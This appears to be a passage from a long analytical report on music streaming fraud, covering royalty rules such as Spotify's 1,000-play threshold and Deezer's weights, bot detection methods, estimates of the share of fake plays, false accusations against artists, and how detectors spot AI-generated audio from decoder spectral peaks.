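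The independent labels' view is more mixed. Fowler and Bassett (2025) reviewed the new rules in *Combating the Emergence of a Two-Tier Music Streaming Market*, written for IMPALA, the European association of independent music companies. They credit Spotify's charges with removing much of the fraud that was easiest to catch. But they say more sophisticated operators can keep releasing music under new names or move to services with weaker protection, and elsewhere they say the industry's measures have had "little real effect".

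### Making some plays worth less

Spotify also changed its rules for what it calls functional recordings, such as white noise, nature sounds, sound effects and silence. People often leave these on for hours, and some uploaders had cut them into 30-second tracks to earn more royalties. Since April 2024, a noise track has had to be at least two minutes long to earn royalties. Spotify planned to pay only a fraction of the music rate for noise, and Soundrop's *Spotify monetization eligibility and sales reports* gives the reduction as 80%.

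This lowers the revenue per play and the number of plays that fit into an hour. A bot account playing 30-second noise tracks nonstop could previously generate 86,400 plays a month, worth $432 at half a cent each. With two-minute tracks at a fifth of the rate, it would generate 21,600 plays worth $21.60, a 95% cut. The account would still earn back a $10 subscription. Vulfpeck's silent album, with its 30-second tracks, would now earn no recording royalties.

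However, the rule only covers noise. A 30-second song still earns a full royalty once it passes the threshold, so someone with a music generator can avoid the rule by making short songs instead of noise recordings.

Deezer, a French service with a much smaller audience than Spotify's, changed the value of ordinary music as well. In September 2023 it launched artist-centric payment, which it had developed with Universal Music. This is a pro rata pool in which some plays count more than others. If wᵢ is the weight of a play of track i, then:

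Track i receives R × wᵢsᵢ / (sum of weight × plays over all tracks)

According to Deezer, an ordinary play has a weight of one, which doubles if the artist has more than 1,000 plays in the month from at least 500 different listeners. The weight also doubles if the listener searched for the song or found it on one of Deezer's own playlists, rather than through an algorithm's suggestion. A play that meets both conditions is worth four ordinary ones. Complete Music Update (2025) reported in January that Sacem, the French songwriters' collecting society, had joined the system, which extended it from recording royalties to songwriting royalties.

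The weights reduce the revenue per play for a scheme that uses thousands of obscure artist names. But Deezer counts plays per artist rather than per track, so an operator could put 1,000 songs under one name and play each once a month. The operator would need 500 accounts to reach 500 listeners, and could use software to search for the titles as a fan would. If undetected, the operator would earn the highest rate on the service.

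Deezer's limit on individual users is a better defence. RouteNote's *Deezer’s CEO reveals new dimension to royalty changes* reported that Deezer would "rebalance" the influence of anyone who played more than 1,000 tracks in a month. Jeronimo Folgueira, then chief executive, said the average user played 600 and anything above 1,000 was "very prone to abuse". The distributor iMusician says in its guide *How much does Deezer pay artists* that the cap is still in force and that plays beyond 1,000 add nothing to the user's total contribution.

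If a subscription costs $10, Deezer passes on two-thirds of it, and all plays have the same weight, then at 600 plays per subscriber each play is worth about 1.1 cents. A bot account running at Smith's estimated rate of 19,080 plays a month would collect $212 without the cap and $11.11 with it.

That is a profit of just over a dollar, before the cost of the songs and computers. The weights can raise or lower that profit. If the average play on Deezer counts double and the operator's plays do not, the account collects $5.56 and loses money. If the operator's plays count four times instead, it collects $22. The cap removes most of the profit from paid accounts, but 1,000 plays is slightly too high to remove all of it.

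Deezer had also removed more than 26 million tracks by March 2024, over 13% of everything on the service, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Changes to Spotify’s royalty model, including the 1,000 annual streams royalty policy* (2024). They included noise, albums made of copies of a single track, and tracks that nobody had played for a year. A bot operator could easily avoid removal for inactivity by having its accounts play every track at least once.

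### Why user-centric payment defeats paid bots

User-centric payment takes Deezer's idea of limiting each user's influence much further, by keeping each subscriber's money for the tracks that person played. If a subscriber pays p and the service passes on a share β, then a track with s of that subscriber's S plays receives:

β × p × s / S

If a bot account plays only the operator's tracks, those tracks receive the full share of its subscription fee that the service passes on, which is less than the fee itself. With a $10 subscription and two-thirds passed on, the operator gets back $6.67 and loses $3.33, whether the account plays one song a month or 19,080.

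Smith's original 1,040 accounts would have cost up to $10,400 a month and returned $6,933. He had expected more than $99,000. Adding accounts would only have increased his losses, and no number of AI songs would have helped. Revenue per play falls in exact proportion as the number of plays rises.

The argument depends on the operator paying for the account, and hijackers don't pay. If the real owner plays 600 tracks a month and an intruder plays another 600, the intruder takes half of the $6.67, or about $3.33. Pro rata payment at half a cent per play would have given the intruder $3, which is about the same.

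An account that its owner pays for but never uses is far more valuable to an intruder, who could play one song and receive the entire $6.67. Under pro rata payment, that play would earn half a cent. One play a month is also much harder to notice than thousands. User-centric payment therefore rewards controlling many other people's accounts instead of playing songs around the clock. A service that adopted it would need better protection against stolen passwords.

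It also would not deter people who buy plays for chart positions or publicity rather than royalties.

SoundCloud launched a user-centric scheme called "fan-powered royalties" in March 2021, one of the industry experiments with new payment models that Fowler and Bassett list. Few other services have followed. King's College London's *Why musicians are leaving Spotify* reports that Tidal ended its experiment after two years, and describes Deezer's cap as a limited version of user-centric payment.

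User-centric payment would redistribute money among honest musicians too. On a service with two subscribers who each contribute $6.67, one might play 100 tracks a month, all by a jazz trio, while the other plays 1,900 by a pop singer. The trio has 5% of the plays, so it would receive 67 cents under pro rata payment but $6.67 under user-centric payment.

The trio gains because its listener plays relatively little music, not because the trio is small. A superstar with many casual fans would also gain, while an obscure act whose fans listen all day would lose. VUT supports user-centric payment mainly because it considers it fairer. It points out that someone who plays only niche music on Spotify may now be paying only for artists they never hear, if all their favourites fall below the threshold.

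### What small artists lose

Both sides roughly agree on how much money the threshold moves. Tony van Veen, in *Spotify Responds*, estimated that it cost artists $46.9 million in 2024. Van Veen runs Disc Makers, which sells CDs and vinyl to musicians, so his company benefits if they lose faith in streaming. He started with data from the research company Luminate, which showed that 175.5 million tracks, or 87% of the total, had fewer than 1,000 plays. He then assumed an average of 81 plays per track and a third of a cent per play.

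Spotify replied that tracks below the threshold represented about 0.5% of a royalty pool of more than $10 billion. That is about $50 million, but the pool includes songwriters' royalties, which the threshold does not affect. Recordings receive four-fifths of the pool, so their share is $40 million, the same as Spotify's estimate of these small payments for 2022.

The agreement may be partly luck, because Van Veen's data covers 202 million tracks, while Spotify said in late 2023 it had more than 100 million. Luminate was probably counting music on other services as well. The same problem affects Nialler9's *Why 88% of Spotify songs didn’t make any revenue last year* (2026), which applies Luminate's figure for all available tracks in 2025 to Spotify. Saying that most tracks earn nothing under the rule is safer than giving an exact percentage.

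Spotify argues that artists gained little from the royalties on the affected tracks. Its *Why don't songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams earn recording royalties* (2024) says these tracks earned an average of two cents a month. Distributors usually require a balance of $2 to $50 before an artist can withdraw anything, and banks may charge for the transfer, so many of these payments never reached the artists.

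This argument is convincing for a hobbyist with one song, but less so for a musician with several albums, because labels and distributors add up the earnings from all of an artist's tracks. A band with 40 songs that each receive 900 plays a year has 36,000 plays, worth about $119 at van Veen's rate. Under the threshold rule, the band receives nothing for the recordings.

Labels with large catalogues have the same problem on a bigger scale. VUT compares a label whose 1,000 songs each get 500 plays with one whose 500 songs each get 1,000 plays. Both have half a million plays, but Spotify pays only the second. The rule treats the first label much like an operator who has spread fake plays over a huge catalogue, because their play counts look similar.

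Small markets and specialist genres seem to suffer most. Complete Music Update's *Artists from South East Europe at risk of cultural erasure* describes a survey of independent labels in South East Europe by ANMIP-BG, a Bulgarian trade group. In the survey, 65% said the threshold had significantly affected their revenue, and another 20% reported a slight decrease. According to Loudest's *Spotify’s 1,000-Stream Threshold Faces Criticism From Southeast European Indie Labels*, Spotify objected that the survey was too small to represent the market and that many of the region's rights holders were earning more, citing revenue growth of 26.9% in Romania in 2024.

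Neither side's evidence settles the question. The survey's 71 respondents described their own losses and had an interest in the answer. But Romania's growth doesn't disprove those losses, since a market can grow quickly while its smallest labels lose money. Fowler and Bassett report that initial feedback to IMPALA suggested most labels had some unpaid tracks on Spotify but made up for them with higher payments on the rest. Labels specialising in jazz, traditional music or less widely spoken languages were losing money overall.

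The effect is harsher at Amazon Music, which adopted the same 1,000-play threshold but has less than a third of Spotify's paying subscribers, so a track must be more than three times as popular with Amazon's audience to qualify. Fowler and Bassett say Amazon has stopped paying some well-known independent labels for 70% of their recordings. These are the labels' least-played recordings, however, and may have brought in only a small part of their income.

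*Sound Bias*, a statistical study, followed artists with audiences of different sizes for 21 months around Spotify's change. It reports that market share growth fell 20% for artists with 10,000 to 100,000 listeners, while those who were already rising captured nearly all the gains. The study attributes this to gradual changes in Spotify's recommendations.

Redistributing 0.5% of the pool could not have done this by itself, and many of these artists' songs would have been well above the threshold anyway. Spotify introduced its charges and noise rules in the same month, so the effect of any one policy is hard to isolate. The finding is worth following up, but it is weak evidence that the threshold held these artists back.

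### Where the withheld money goes

Spotify leaves the money it withholds from small tracks in the pool for qualifying tracks rather than keeping it, so the most popular artists receive the most. Kenny Barr, a researcher at the copyright centre CREATe, concluded that superstars and major rights holders stood to gain most from the change.

The amounts are small for any one artist. An increase of about 0.5% adds $50 for an act that earns $10,000 a year from its recordings, and $5,000 for one that earns $1 million. Spotify said its three new policies together would direct an extra $1 billion to "emerging and professional artists" over five years. The threshold can supply only about $200 million to $250 million of that, so the rest would have to come from the measures against noise and fake plays.

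VUT suggested several ways to reduce the harm. Spotify could hold the royalties from a track's first 999 plays and release them when it qualifies. It could apply the threshold to an artist's whole catalogue, or exempt labels that it has verified. It could also give the withheld money to tracks with between 1,000 and 2,000 plays, rather than sharing it with global stars.

Holding the early royalties would let the new band in VUT's example eventually collect for its first 750 plays, but it wouldn't help songs that never reach the threshold. Exempting verified labels would help those songs, but the service would have to verify labels accurately. Smith repeatedly assured his distributors that his music was legitimate, and at least some of them accepted his assurances for years.

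Fowler and Bassett propose looking at upload or storage fees for companies that deliver vast numbers of low-value recordings. An annual fee of $1 per track, for example, would cost a musician with 40 songs $40 and an operator with 200,000 songs $200,000. Fees would discourage people from leaving old or experimental recordings online, so they would hurt some of the same labels as the threshold unless they applied only to very large uploads.

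### Penalising the wrong people

Penalties can also fall on the wrong people, because a service may know that plays are fake without knowing who bought them. Fraudsters often add real artists' songs to the playlists their bots use, so that the bot accounts look more like ordinary listeners. The distributor EmuBands says in *How to Avoid Spotify Penalty Fines* that it has found artists in this position who had no idea it was happening. Spotify still charged €10 for the affected track, and EmuBands passes such charges on to its customers.

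For a small artist, that can be more than the song earns. At a third of a cent per play, it takes about 3,300 plays to make $11. Fowler and Bassett say that some distributors have also dropped customers whose songs appeared on fraudulent playlists.

Artists can appeal, but the process is slow and indirect. Spotify tells them to send evidence of their legitimate promotion to their label or distributor, which then takes up the case. CD Baby, another distributor, acknowledges that a penalty "does not always mean intentional misconduct" but tells customers it cannot reverse Spotify's or Apple's decisions. IMPALA's *Streaming Manipulation Guidance for Members* (2026) warns labels that services may send them back and forth between companies, and recommends having a direct contact at each service.

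Passing the charges on also makes them less effective. Spotify wanted to give distributors a reason to stop working with known fraudsters, but a distributor that can recover every charge from its customers has less reason to check them. It still has some reason, because it loses money when a customer used a false name or an empty bank card. Professional fraudsters are more likely to do this than honest bands, so honest customers are the easiest to collect from.

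IMPALA supports penalties as long as there are checks to prevent wrongful ones, and wants services to explain why they removed particular plays. Apple has since moved in that direction, announcing a "Disguised Listening Report" on September 28, 2026 that shows labels and distributors where someone used their music to hide the manipulation of other recordings. A label could use the report to defend an artist whose songs appeared in a bot's playlist, if Apple has correctly identified which songs were the target and which were the disguise.

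## 2021 to 2026: measuring and detecting fake listening

Apple's new report, like every penalty for fake plays, depends on how well the service can recognise them. A service cannot tell directly whether anyone is listening, so it has to work out whether a person chose the music from records of accounts, devices, internet addresses and the time each track started. Software that analyses the sound of a track can suggest that a machine made the music, but not who streamed it.

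### What gives a bot away

The most obvious sign is volume. *Sequential Modelling with Applications to Music Recommendation, Fact-Checking, and Speed Reading* (2021) describes the listening of 200,000 Spotify premium users in April and May 2019. They averaged 220 sessions of about ten tracks each over the two months, or roughly 36 tracks a day. Smith's estimate of 636 a day is nearly 18 times that. The paper starts a new session after 20 minutes without music, so a bot playing at Smith's rate without a break would have had a single session of about 38,800 tracks over the same two months.

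An operator can avoid these checks by playing fewer tracks, but the timing of the plays may still look automated. *Project Qualia* (2026) examined the listening logs of 200 randomly chosen users and found 12 accounts with mechanically even gaps between tracks, which is consistent with bots. These accounts were 6% of the sample but made only 0.77% of the plays, so they played about an eighth as much as the average user, and a limit on volume would probably have missed them. But nobody confirmed that they were bots, and a programmer can easily add random pauses to make the gaps uneven.

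Services therefore combine many signals. *Stream manipulation* (2023), a French study by CNM, describes what three services were doing in 2021. Spotify looked at skips, location, device, subscription type and sudden changes in a track's plays. The French service Qobuz looked for unusually long periods of continuous listening and for users who played one artist, label or distributor unusually often.

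Deezer found that 65% of the fake plays it detected in France came from computers rather than phones, and 54% came from family plans. Both figures fit Smith's methods well. But they cover only plays that Deezer's software flagged, so they may partly reflect how the software identifies fakes.

Links between accounts can reveal fraud more clearly than the activity of any one account. Smith ran 20 accounts on each rented computer and paid for the accounts with a small set of debit cards. Katherine Reilly, a former federal prosecutor who supervised the charges against him, said in the panel discussion *This Masquerade* (Soni, Sinner and colleagues, 2025) that if one member of a family plan is in the Philippines and another is in Mexico, the service should at least check whether they are a real family. She also said that fraudsters now use virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location,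 to look like hundreds of unrelated people.

All of these signals have innocent explanations. A café may play music from one computer all day, and a real family may have a daughter working abroad. Fans also coordinate to play new singles on repeat and get them into the charts. In the *Project Qualia* sample, the Korean group BTS and related acts accounted for 5.8% of all plays, more than seven times as many as the suspected bots.

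### From signals to a decision

The simplest way to combine the signals is an anomaly score, which measures how far an account is from normal. If xₖ is an account's value for signal k, μₖ and σₖ are the average and standard deviation among ordinary users, and wₖ is the importance of the signal, then a basic version is:

Score = sum of wₖ × (xₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

An account with a high enough score counts as suspicious, even if no single signal is extreme. Deezer's 2021 system was broadly similar, although CNM does not give its formula. The system added up many indicators each day to decide whether an account was fraudulent, and Deezer removed all of that day's plays from the accounts it flagged.

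Scoring each account separately can miss a thousand bots that each behave plausibly. Graph methods instead link each account to every track it played, then search for sets of accounts and tracks with far more links between them than chance would produce.

*ORFEL* (2015), a paper on fake product recommendations, uses a precise definition of this pattern, called lockstep behaviour. Users are in lockstep if they all recommended the same set of products and the recommendations for each product fell within a limited time window. A looser version requires only a certain percentage of the possible links between users and products. In music, 100 accounts and 50 unknown songs have 5,000 possible links. Ordinary listeners would produce almost none of them, so even 4,000 would be very suspicious, and an operator would gain little by having each bot skip a few songs.

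*On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (2018) adds a second kind of graph, which links accounts to the internet addresses, devices and times of day they use. This graph may connect bots that share computers, even if they never play the same songs. Finding the most suspicious group can be computationally infeasible, as Ghosh and colleagues proved for artists, but a service only needs to find groups suspicious enough to investigate.

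It also helps to know how many operators are involved. *Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems* (2018) studied fake reviews in Google's app store and tried to separate the accounts of different fraudsters. Its algorithm cuts a loosely connected group of accounts in two. If both halves are more tightly connected than the whole, it assigns each half to a different person and repeats the process on each. The method could help a streaming service distinguish a business that sells plays to many artists from someone like Smith, who mostly used his bots for himself.

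Fraudsters can respond by camouflaging their fake activity. According to the same paper, they had learned to add reviews of popular apps, much as bot operators add well-known songs to their playlists. A detector can counter this by giving less weight to popular tracks. Playing the same global hit does little to link two accounts, but accounts that both played an obscure track such as "Zygotic Washstands" probably have something in common.

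Supervised classifiers, the third main method, learn from examples already labelled as real or fake. Reliable labels are hard to get. The app store researchers had 23 fraudsters who revealed which accounts they controlled, and used this information to set the algorithm's threshold. Streaming services rarely get such confessions, and if they train a classifier on plays that their existing system caught, it may learn to overlook the same frauds that system misses.

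These methods can work well in the right conditions. *FLOCK* (2016) looked for fake viewers of live video by finding broadcasts with abnormal audiences, then picking out the fake views. More than 98% of the broadcasts it flagged had bots. In large attacks, it found over 90% of the fake views, and over 90% of the views it flagged were fake. But a large attack on one broadcast is much easier to find than a few plays a day on each of 200,000 songs.

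None of these four detection papers tested music streaming, and the services disclose little about their own systems. Jon Glass, a senior lawyer at Warner Music, told the panel that the services' signals are "sort of their secret sauce". CNM says account-level checks at Qobuz and Deezer led to some false positives, but doesn't say how many.

### Why spreading the plays leaves other traces

Smith's large catalogue hid him from checks on individual songs, but it did much less to disguise his accounts or his income. Here is how his average of about 65 million plays a month would look at different levels, again assuming 200,000 songs, with ten per artist name:

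| What a company examines | Plays a month | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| One song | 325 | An obscure song |
| One artist name | 3,250 | A small act |
| One bot account at 636 plays a day | 19,080 | About 18 ordinary users |
| Everything that pays Smith | 65 million | A famous musician |

Smith could have spread his plays across more accounts too, but accounts cost far more than AI songs. He would have needed about 60,000 accounts to bring the plays per account down to the 2019 Spotify average. At $10 each, they would have cost $600,000 a month, while 65 million plays at 0.3 cents each would have brought in $195,000. Even if family plans had cut the cost by two-thirds, he would only have roughly broken even before other expenses.

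Checks on accounts are therefore harder to evade profitably than checks on songs. The main exception is hijacked accounts, which come with a real person's listening history. CNM lists several ways to obtain them, including trying leaked passwords and infecting computers with a virus. Better account checks may push some operators towards hijacking.

The signal in the last row of the table is the hardest to disguise, but only some companies can see it. If an operator uses four distributors and thousands of artist names, a streaming service may not know that one person receives the money. A distributor knows its own customers. However, Patra Sinner, general counsel of the distributor Symphonic, told the panel that services share only limited data, which makes it hard to penalise a client.

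The MLC gets data from many services and pays the songwriter, so it could question Smith's enormous output without analysing any listeners. That check would work less well against an operator who registered the songs under hundreds of songwriters' names, though each name would need a way to receive the money.

Comparing a song's play counts across services can also expose fake plays. A track with 50,000 plays on one service and 40 on all the others needs an explanation. CNM notes that labels and distributors can make this comparison even though they know less about individual users than the services do.

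According to Reilly, one service identified what Smith was doing and removed him quickly, but he moved to another and lasted much longer there.

### What the companies now share

In June 2023 distributors and streaming services founded the Music Fights Fraud Alliance to fight streaming fraud. The founders included Spotify, Amazon Music, DistroKid, TuneCore, CD Baby and Symphonic, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Merlin joins Music Fights Fraud Alliance to tackle streaming fraud*. YouTube Music and SoundCloud joined later. By April 2026 the Alliance had more than 35 members, according to SoundExchange's *Music Fights Fraud Alliance Elects New Leaders and Welcomes 12 New Members* (2026). It had also expanded its work to fraud involving songwriters' royalties.

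Competitors can't simply exchange customer files, so the Alliance uses an intermediary, the National Cyber-Forensics and Training Alliance, which had already done similar work with banks. Symphonic's *Music Platforms Unite to Form Industry-Wide Anti-Fraud Alliance* (2023) describes it as a non-profit partnership between companies, government and academia. *Integrity First*, by Merlin, which negotiates licences for independent labels, says that it helps to run a shared database of "identified fraud markers".

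Neither Merlin nor the Alliance's 2026 announcement specifies what counts as a marker. Sinner said members built a system to collect anonymised information and had to consider privacy law and their obligations to clients. In principle, a distributor that dropped someone like Smith could warn others before they accepted the same person. The announcement gives no figure for how much fraud this has prevented.

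A shared database is also useful only if the companies fraudsters use take part. In September 2026 IFPI, which represents record companies worldwide, launched a separate Streaming Integrity Initiative whose participants promise to share data where the law allows. Houghton (2026), in *IFPI unites CD Baby, Sony, UMG & More To Fight AI Streams*, notes that DistroKid and TuneCore were missing from the launch, although both belong to the older Alliance. DistroKid handles an estimated 30% to 40% of new uploads.

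Some services and royalty collectors also buy detection from outside companies. Billboard's *The MLC Partners With Beatdapp to Fight Streaming Fraud* (2024) describes the best known, Beatdapp, which analyses data for labels, distributors and services. In its own sales material, *We find missing royalties & identify streaming fraud*, Beatdapp claims that models trained on data from several services catch up to 14% more fraud than a single service could. This is a modest gain, since a service that was catching 50 of every 100 fake plays would then catch 57 at most.

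### How much listening is fake?

Estimates range from about 1% of plays to 10% or more, partly because they measure different things:

| Source | Plays covered | Method | Fake share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNM, from Spotify | France, 2021 | Patterns on tracks and albums | 1.14% |
| CNM, from Qobuz | France, 2021 | Unusual periods on user accounts | 1.6% |
| CNM, from Deezer | France, 2021 | Daily assessment of user accounts | 2.6% |
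| Deezer | Whole service, 2025 | Not disclosed | 8% |
| Beatdapp | Many services | Attributed to the services' own estimates | At least 10% |

The French culture minister commissioned the CNM study during a parliamentary debate. Thiellay (2023), CNM's president, called it the first documented study of its kind in the world. CNM put the number of fake plays detected in France at between one and three billion, but warned against comparing or adding up the services' figures because their methods differed. YouTube, Apple Music and Amazon Music were unable or unwilling to provide the data CNM requested.

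In the study, 85% of the plays flagged as fake on Spotify were of tracks outside the 10,000 most popular, compared with 82% on Deezer and 56% on Qobuz. Qobuz also flagged 13% of all plays of its ten most popular tracks. Its method may partly explain why it flagged so many plays of popular tracks, because it flags users who play one artist too often, and these could include devoted fans with a favourite album.

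Deezer's data also suggests that fraud was much more common outside the largest music companies. Universal, Sony, Warner, Believe and Wagram accounted for 75% of Deezer's plays in France but only 45% of the fake ones. About 1.5% of their plays were fake, which implies a rate of nearly 6% for everyone else. The five companies' figures left out the distributors they own that serve independent musicians, so "everyone else" may include some of their customers.

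Deezer (2026) gives a figure of 8%, three times the company's 2021 figure for France. Fraud may well have grown, but the newer figure covers more countries, and better detection raises the measured total even when fraud stays the same. CNM reported that a new algorithm one company introduced in early 2022 significantly increased the fraud it detected. AI-made tracks received at most about 3% of Deezer's plays in 2025, so most of the fake plays must have been on other music.

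All the services' figures have another limitation. Suppose T is the true share of plays that are fake and d is the fraction of those that a service detects. Then:

Detected share = d × T

Fake plays that still get paid = (1 − d) × T

The share of plays that a service detects as fake doesn't show how many fake plays it misses. If Deezer's 8% represents four-fifths of all fake plays, the true share is 10% and 2% of plays go undetected. If it represents half, the true share is 16% and 8% go undetected. Apple's "well below 1%" has the same limitation.

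Beatdapp's estimate is the most widely quoted and the hardest to check. Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud costs the global music industry $2bn a year* reports the company's claim that fraud takes about $2 billion a year from artists. That is about 10% of the $20.4 billion that recorded music earned from streaming in 2024, according to IFPI. If 10% is the share of plays that are fake, the loss should be smaller than $2 billion, because services don't pay for the fake plays they detect.

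Beatdapp's other statements have varied. In *Does Music Need a Middle Man to Fight Streaming Fraud* (2022), co-founder Morgan Hayduk said that even 2% slipping through would be significant, about $250 million a year in the United States, and he thought the real share was higher. In 2025 he told McEvoy that the worldwide loss was "a billion dollars minimum". Ghosh and colleagues cite an older estimate of $300 million a year. Beatdapp sells fraud detection, so it benefits when people believe the problem is large, while streaming services may prefer to appear to have little fraud.

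The best evidence suggests that at least a few percent of plays on some services are fake. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much money still reaches fraudsters. In October 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Music Streaming Fraud* inquiry, which Congress requested, began collecting evidence on how common this fraud is.

### When the detector is wrong

Because most plays are real, even an accurate detector can wrongly flag many of them. Suppose 2% of plays are fake, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of real plays. Out of 100,000 plays, it would correctly flag 1,800 and wrongly flag 980, so more than a third of the flagged plays would be real. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the wrongly flagged plays to 98, or about 5% of those flagged.

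A service can also correctly detect fake plays but wrongly blame the artist for them. Before joining Symphonic, Sinner managed a musician and turned down an offer from a marketing company. The company promoted the musician anyway, and plays of a couple of his tracks "went through the roof" over a weekend. Sinner was afraid that the streaming services would notice just before a new release, and he didn't know whether reporting the problem would attract more suspicion. The company stopped after a few days and then asked to be paid.

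Small artists are especially vulnerable to this. One distributor says Spotify penalises tracks when 90% of their plays are fake. At that cutoff, a song with 100 real plays a month would need only 900 fake ones to be penalised, which a single bot account at Smith's estimated rate could produce in a day and a half. A song with a million real plays would need nine million.

According to CNM, the service usually notifies the label or distributor, which questions the artist and sends back an explanation. Without a satisfactory explanation, the service imposes a penalty, which may include taking the track down. An innocent artist may have no explanation to give. Sinner's client might have had a message turning down the marketing company, but an artist whose song a stranger added to a bot playlist would have no such message.

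Services have a good reason to keep some of their evidence secret. In Yu's model, a cheater cares about the largest number of plays a fake user can generate without detection. If services published their exact limits, they would reveal that number, and operators could set their bots just below it. Glass said services try to show labels they are addressing fraud without revealing how they detect it.

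An artist can respond to an accusation without seeing the detection formula. The dates, countries and playlists involved would often be enough to check whether a radio appearance or a viral video explains a sudden rise. One company told CNM that it was already sending labels and distributors daily reports of suspicious plays, followed by monthly details of the ones it removed. Fraudsters could learn something from this information too, but much less than from the detection limits themselves.

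How much evidence a service needs should also depend on what it plans to do. An artist loses about $3 if a service wrongly excludes 1,000 plays, but can lose months of income and a place in listeners' playlists if it wrongly removes an album. Automated scores may be good enough for excluding plays, but for removing albums it is better to follow Reilly's advice to the panel that AI can flag a problem, "but then someone has to look at it."

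## 2024 to 2026: detecting machine-made audio

An employee reviewing a flagged account can check its devices, locations and playlists, but may not be able to tell by listening whether a machine made the music. Streaming services and distributors increasingly use AI-audio detectors, which are classifiers that predict from the sound file whether a generative model produced it. A detector could test a claim like the one Smith's representatives made, that he had not used AI, but a positive result is not evidence of fraud.

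### What listeners can hear

Deezer (2025) commissioned a listening test from the research company Ipsos. In October 2025, Ipsos asked 9,000 adults in eight countries to judge whether each of three tracks was fully AI-generated, meaning that a generative model had produced all the audio, including any vocals. Two of the tracks were AI songs and one was real, and 97% of the participants failed. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three were rock, and the human track came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

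Deezer's summary, that 97% "couldn't tell the difference", is a little too strong. Participants apparently had to classify all three tracks correctly to pass, so someone who got two right still failed. But they also did worse than random guessing, which would get all three right 12.5% of the time. Only 3% of participants did. If they had the same chance p of being right on each track, then p³ = 0.03 and p is about 31%.

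These clips therefore seem to have misled people. Perhaps the AI songs sounded more like a typical modern recording than the 1970 album did. Three rock clips are weak evidence of how well people would do with other music. Deezer also now sells a detector, so it benefits if people believe they need one.

Listeners also suspect human-made music of being AI-generated. Lee Neitzel, an American musician with more than 30 years of experience, asked 210 strangers to review his new version of a song from 2010. About 10% of the responses mentioned AI, according to 凤凰网's *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026), a Chinese report on false accusations against musicians.

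A trained musician may notice more. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) found AI tracks with more than ten piano notes at once, wind parts that leave no time to breathe, and singing that follows the rhythm without forming words. But electronic producers deliberately write unplayable parts, and many human singers are hard to understand.

### How a generator leaves marks in the sound

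Many detectors ignore the composition and look for traces of the software that produced the sound. A CD-quality recording contains 44,100 numbers per second for each channel, too many for most models to plan a song one number at a time. *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025) explains that generators usually have one part, often similar to a language model, that writes a compressed version of the song, and a decoder that expands it into a sound wave.

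The decoder does this in stages. Encodec, which the generator MusicGen uses, has four layers that multiply the number of values per second by 8, 5, 4 and 2, or 320 in total. It turns 150 values per second into audio with 48,000.

Each of these layers puts zeros between the values it receives, then smooths the result with a short filter that it learned in training. The zeros cause the trouble. Suppose a layer that doubles the rate receives a constant signal:

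1, 1, 1, 1 becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0

The new signal is a constant 0.5 plus an alternation between +0.5 and −0.5. That alternation is a tone that the input did not contain. If the layer receives 6,000 values per second and puts out 12,000, the pattern repeats 6,000 times a second, producing a 6,000 Hz tone.

The Fourier transform, which measures how much of each frequency a signal contains, shows that the same thing happens with any input. If values x[n] arrive at a rate of r per second, the transform at frequency f is:

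X(f) = sum over n of x[n] × e^(−2πi × f × n / r)

Adding r to f multiplies each term by e^(−2πi × n), which equals 1 for every whole number n, so X repeats every r Hz. This normally doesn't matter, because a signal with r values per second can only represent frequencies up to r/2, and the repeats lie beyond that limit.

Now let the layer multiply the rate by k. It inserts k − 1 zeros after each value, so x[n] moves to position k × n and the new rate is k × r. The zeros add nothing to the sum, and the two k's cancel:

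V(f) = sum over n of x[n] × e^(−2πi × f × kn / kr) = X(f)

The transform is unchanged, but the signal can now represent frequencies up to kr/2. This wider range includes copies of the original spectrum that were outside the old range.

The copies are easy to spot because signals inside a decoder tend to have an average well away from zero. One reason is that many networks replace negative numbers with zero, which pushes the average up. The average counts as a frequency of 0 Hz and forms a tall peak there, so the copied peaks appear at:

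0, r, 2r, 3r and so on, up to kr/2

A layer that multiplies the rate by eight creates five peaks, including the one at zero. Later layers copy the peaks from earlier ones. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), a second paper from Deezer's researchers, calculates that Encodec's four layers produce 161 peaks, one every 150 Hz from zero to 24,000 Hz. The learned filters weaken some peaks but are usually too short to remove them all.

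The positions of the peaks depend on how the developer arranged the model's layers, not on the music it learned from. To check this, the researchers trained a decoder called DAC four times, twice on the same music with different random starting values and twice on other collections. The peaks appeared in the same places each time. A company that keeps the same layers can therefore improve its songs a great deal without removing the peaks.

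Synthetic speech has similar marks. *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (2026) examines a voice generator in which one layer receives 5,512.5 values per second, and predicts a possible peak at 5,512.5 Hz.

The theory doesn't cover software that writes notes for ordinary digital instruments to play, and Afchar and colleagues left such systems out of their study. Smith's supplier may have used such software in 2018. If so, a detector that looks for decoder marks could have missed Smith's early songs.

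### High scores on familiar generators

A detector can learn to separate human and AI music by an irrelevant difference. If most of the human examples are classical and most of the AI examples are pop, it can score well by recognising classical music. Afchar and colleagues avoided this by making artificial copies of every human track. They took 25,000 tracks from the Free Music Archive, an open collection, and ran each through nine versions of the software that generators use to produce sound. The copies had the same performance and file quality as the original, so a classifier could only tell them apart by the marks the software left.

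Their classifier was right 99.8% of the time using just 0.8 seconds of audio. It also recognised 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from songs that MusicGen had composed, although its training included no composed AI songs. This supports using twins, but the snippets came from only 50 songs, and the classifier's training had already covered MusicGen's decoder.

The detector in the Fourier paper is much simpler. It averages the spectrum over a whole song, which blurs the melody, then subtracts the smooth background and examines the peaks that remain. On the same kind of test, it correctly classified 99.87% of the human tracks and at least 99.6% of the output from each decoder.

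The researchers also tried it on commercial generators, using songs from *SONICS* (2024), a dataset of full-length tracks by Suno and Udio, two popular services that turn a written prompt into a song. The dataset's creators had built their own detector, SpecTTTra, which has about 20 million adjustable numbers, compared with 10,000 in the peak detector. Here is the share of AI songs that each one caught:

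| Generator version | Included in training? | Peak detector | SpecTTTra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v3.5 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Udio 130 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Suno v3 | No | 100% | 96% |
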